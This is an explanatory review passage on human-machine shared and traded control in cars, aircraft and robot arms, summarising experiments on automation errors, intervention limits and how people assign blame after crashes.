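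These errors matter because most of the time nothing is wrong. A driver who misses a fraction *f* of obstacles will hit that fraction when driving alone. At the experiment's rates, the same driver with autopilot would hit 0.061*f* + 0.025(1 − *f*), which is lower only if *f* is above 2.6 percent, or about one obstacle in 38. For haptic control the threshold is about one in 190, though that figure depends on a single collision. Real drivers almost certainly overlook a far smaller fraction of obstacles than either threshold, so at these rates cooperation would cause more collisions than it prevented.

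The rates probably don't carry over to real roads, because the drivers met a new obstacle every 4 or 5 seconds and had barely recovered from one before the next appeared. Faults were also much more common than in real driving, and expecting them would have kept drivers alert. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that their motor was still too strong for the haptic condition, since drivers reacted later when the automation missed an obstacle.

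### A remote arm that makes mistakes

*The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023) varied how often the machine erred. Thirteen people used a hand-held controller to make a distant robot arm sort coloured objects into boxes. In what the researchers call shared control, the person moved the arm near the object and pressed a button, and the robot then did the precise grasping or placing. By the definitions used here, that is traded control, because the person and the robot took turns. In supervisory control, the robot did the task and the person only approved its actions and corrected errors.

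When the robot was reliable, the task took 116 seconds by hand, 83 with shared control and 44 with supervision. Workload also fell, but people paid less attention, looking at the relevant parts of the screen 63 percent of the time with shared control and 48 percent with supervision.

The researchers then programmed one, two or three errors into each set of six actions. The robot either chose the wrong object or box (a sequence error) or chose correctly but missed (a grasping or placing error). People couldn't undo a wrong action once they had let it finish. Five of 78 trials failed with shared control and seven of 78 with supervision, a difference too small to favour either method.

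When the automation made more errors, trials generally took longer and required more physical work. But when errors were occasional, 12 of the 13 participants still preferred supervising it. When errors were frequent, five preferred supervision and five preferred to do everything by hand. Twelve said they would rather use the automation when it missed a grasp than when it chose the wrong object, because a missed grasp takes less effort to correct. Most participants were experienced video game players, and nothing dangerous happened if they failed, so operators of riskier equipment may be more cautious about relying on automation.

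### Share or trade?

De Winter and colleagues wrote up a debate they had staged for their students over ten years. David Abbink argues for haptic shared control in cars, Joost de Winter argues for traded control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink argues that drivers who are responsible for catching the automation's errors should never stop steering. Traded control works in airliners because pilots train extensively, fly in pairs and usually have time to respond, but drivers have none of these advantages. Under haptic shared control, drivers feel continuous force on the wheel, which keeps them informed and in practice. Abbink cites a simulator study in which a sensor failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed on the road, and all those who had handed over the steering went off it. He thinks traded control is better once a manufacturer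 accepts responsibility for the driving.

De Winter replies that sharing control preserves human error for very little gain. In one study on a narrow road, drivers with haptic guidance averaged 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane, compared with 8.7 without it, and drove about 8 km/h faster. When the car begins a lane change that the driver doesn't want, the two will steer against each other. His most important argument concerns emergencies. Using another simulator study, he estimated how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 percent of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. The estimates were 10 collisions with traded control, which disconnected the driver's wheel, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

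He adds that even automation that steered wrongly in a quarter of emergencies would cause fewer crashes than haptic control. By his figures, this is true of strong guidance only if drivers crashed in at least 86 percent of the cases in which the guidance steered wrongly. Guidance strong enough to save a driver who reacts badly is therefore also too strong for most drivers to overrule when it is wrong. But his calculation covers only real emergencies. A system can also intervene when there is no emergency, as the 737 MAX's software did, and a driver whose wheel is disconnected can't counteract the intervention.

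A newer experiment supports part of Abbink's case. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake slower traffic in a simulator while the automation steered. In every automated run it followed a path into a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. With haptic control, drivers reacted sooner, used less force and kept a minimum time to collision about a third of a standard deviation longer than with traded control. The reaction times are hard to compare because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in the two conditions, but this problem doesn't affect the time to collision. Abbink is one of the researchers, and they call the results preliminary, partly because the participants were all young people from one university's community.

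Petermeijer thinks the other two disagree mainly because they have different roads in mind. In simple, structured surroundings, a car can detect its limits early and give the driver plenty of time to take over, so traded control works well. In moderately complex surroundings, the automation may fail without warning, and a driver who is already steering can correct it sooner. In the most complex traffic, he expects drivers to do best alone. He presents this as a hypothesis, and expects traded control to suit more roads as automation improves.

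That has already happened for some cars, such as Waymo's, which drive through busy city centres without anyone at the wheel. The need for shared control therefore depends on how complex the road is for a particular system and how much time its failures leave to respond. A car that can stop itself safely has little need for a human driver, but a lane-keeping system that gives half a second's warning needs one who is already holding the wheel.

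### Limits on the machine's authority

A designer can leave the person in charge and let the machine act only when it must, instead of choosing a weight. In *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate the set of situations in which a collision has become unavoidable. If braking is the only option, a car travelling at 15 metres per second that can slow by 7 metres per second every second needs about 16 metres to stop. The machine can leave the driver alone when an obstacle is 40 metres away, but has to step in as the gap shrinks towards 16 metres. The real calculation also includes steering, skidding and the shape of the obstacle. The researchers estimated the boundary of the set from more than 300 manoeuvres by four drivers, and their controller prevented collisions on a real vehicle by intervening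 only near that boundary. This reduces needless conflict over the wheel, but the boundary is only as accurate as the car's information about the obstacle.

Other systems limit the machine by monitoring the person, for instance by reducing assistance when the pilot's workload leaves an acceptable range. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, identify a flaw in this approach. Faulty assistance changes how the aircraft flies, which changes how hard the pilot works. If the system calculates its limits from the same flight, the limits shift with the fault and keep permitting it.

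Suppose a rule stops the assistance if workload exceeds 1.2 times its level a minute earlier, and a fault raises workload by 10 percent a minute. The fault never triggers the rule, yet after ten minutes the pilot's workload is 2.6 times as high. If the rule instead compared workload with its level before the fault, it would stop the assistance in the second minute.

Uzun and Yildiz propose a fixed reference of this kind. From the moment assistance starts, a computer simulates the same pilot and aircraft flying the same task without assistance. The simulated pilot's workload sets the upper and lower limits for the real pilot's. A third limit caps how far the real flight may depart from the simulated one. At each instant, the system applies the assistance that is closest to the automation's request and within all three limits. Zero assistance always satisfies them, so the system can switch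 the automation off at any time.

They tested the method in a simulation of an F-16 fighter following a changing pitch angle. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot flying alone.

| Assistance | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Working correctly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
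| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The limits removed most of the harm from every fault, but also more than half the benefit when nothing was wrong. A designer would have to decide whether faults are common or severe enough to justify that loss. The tests represented the pilot with an equation, which a real pilot would not match exactly. The method also depends on knowing what the pilot is trying to do. If a gust moved the real aircraft but not the simulated one, the system would attribute the difference to the automation and might withdraw help when the pilot most needed it.

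### Who gets the blame

When a person and a machine both err, people tend to blame the machine less. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate how much each driver was to blame in invented crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine.

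In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the second driver, and about as much when it was a machine as when it was a human. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had erred. People then blamed the human more than the machine, by 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second.

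The difference arose because participants rated the machine lower when its partner was human. A machine that was the main driver averaged 57 with a human partner and 68 with another machine, although it did the same thing in both cases. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine don't explain the gap. The effect disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

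Awad, Levine and colleagues (2019) warned in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* that if juries share this tendency, court cases will put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their systems. They suggested that federal rules may be needed instead. The concern is reasonable, but the participants read short stories, whereas jurors hear evidence about how a system was designed. Crash investigators don't always follow the pattern. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised Uber as well as its operator.

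Drivers may feel less responsible than others hold them to be. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, one driver felt less responsible when the wheel seemed to force a manoeuvre, and another did when the automation was steering and the driver had physically disengaged from the wheel. In a real car with the same kind of automation, both would still have been legally responsible.
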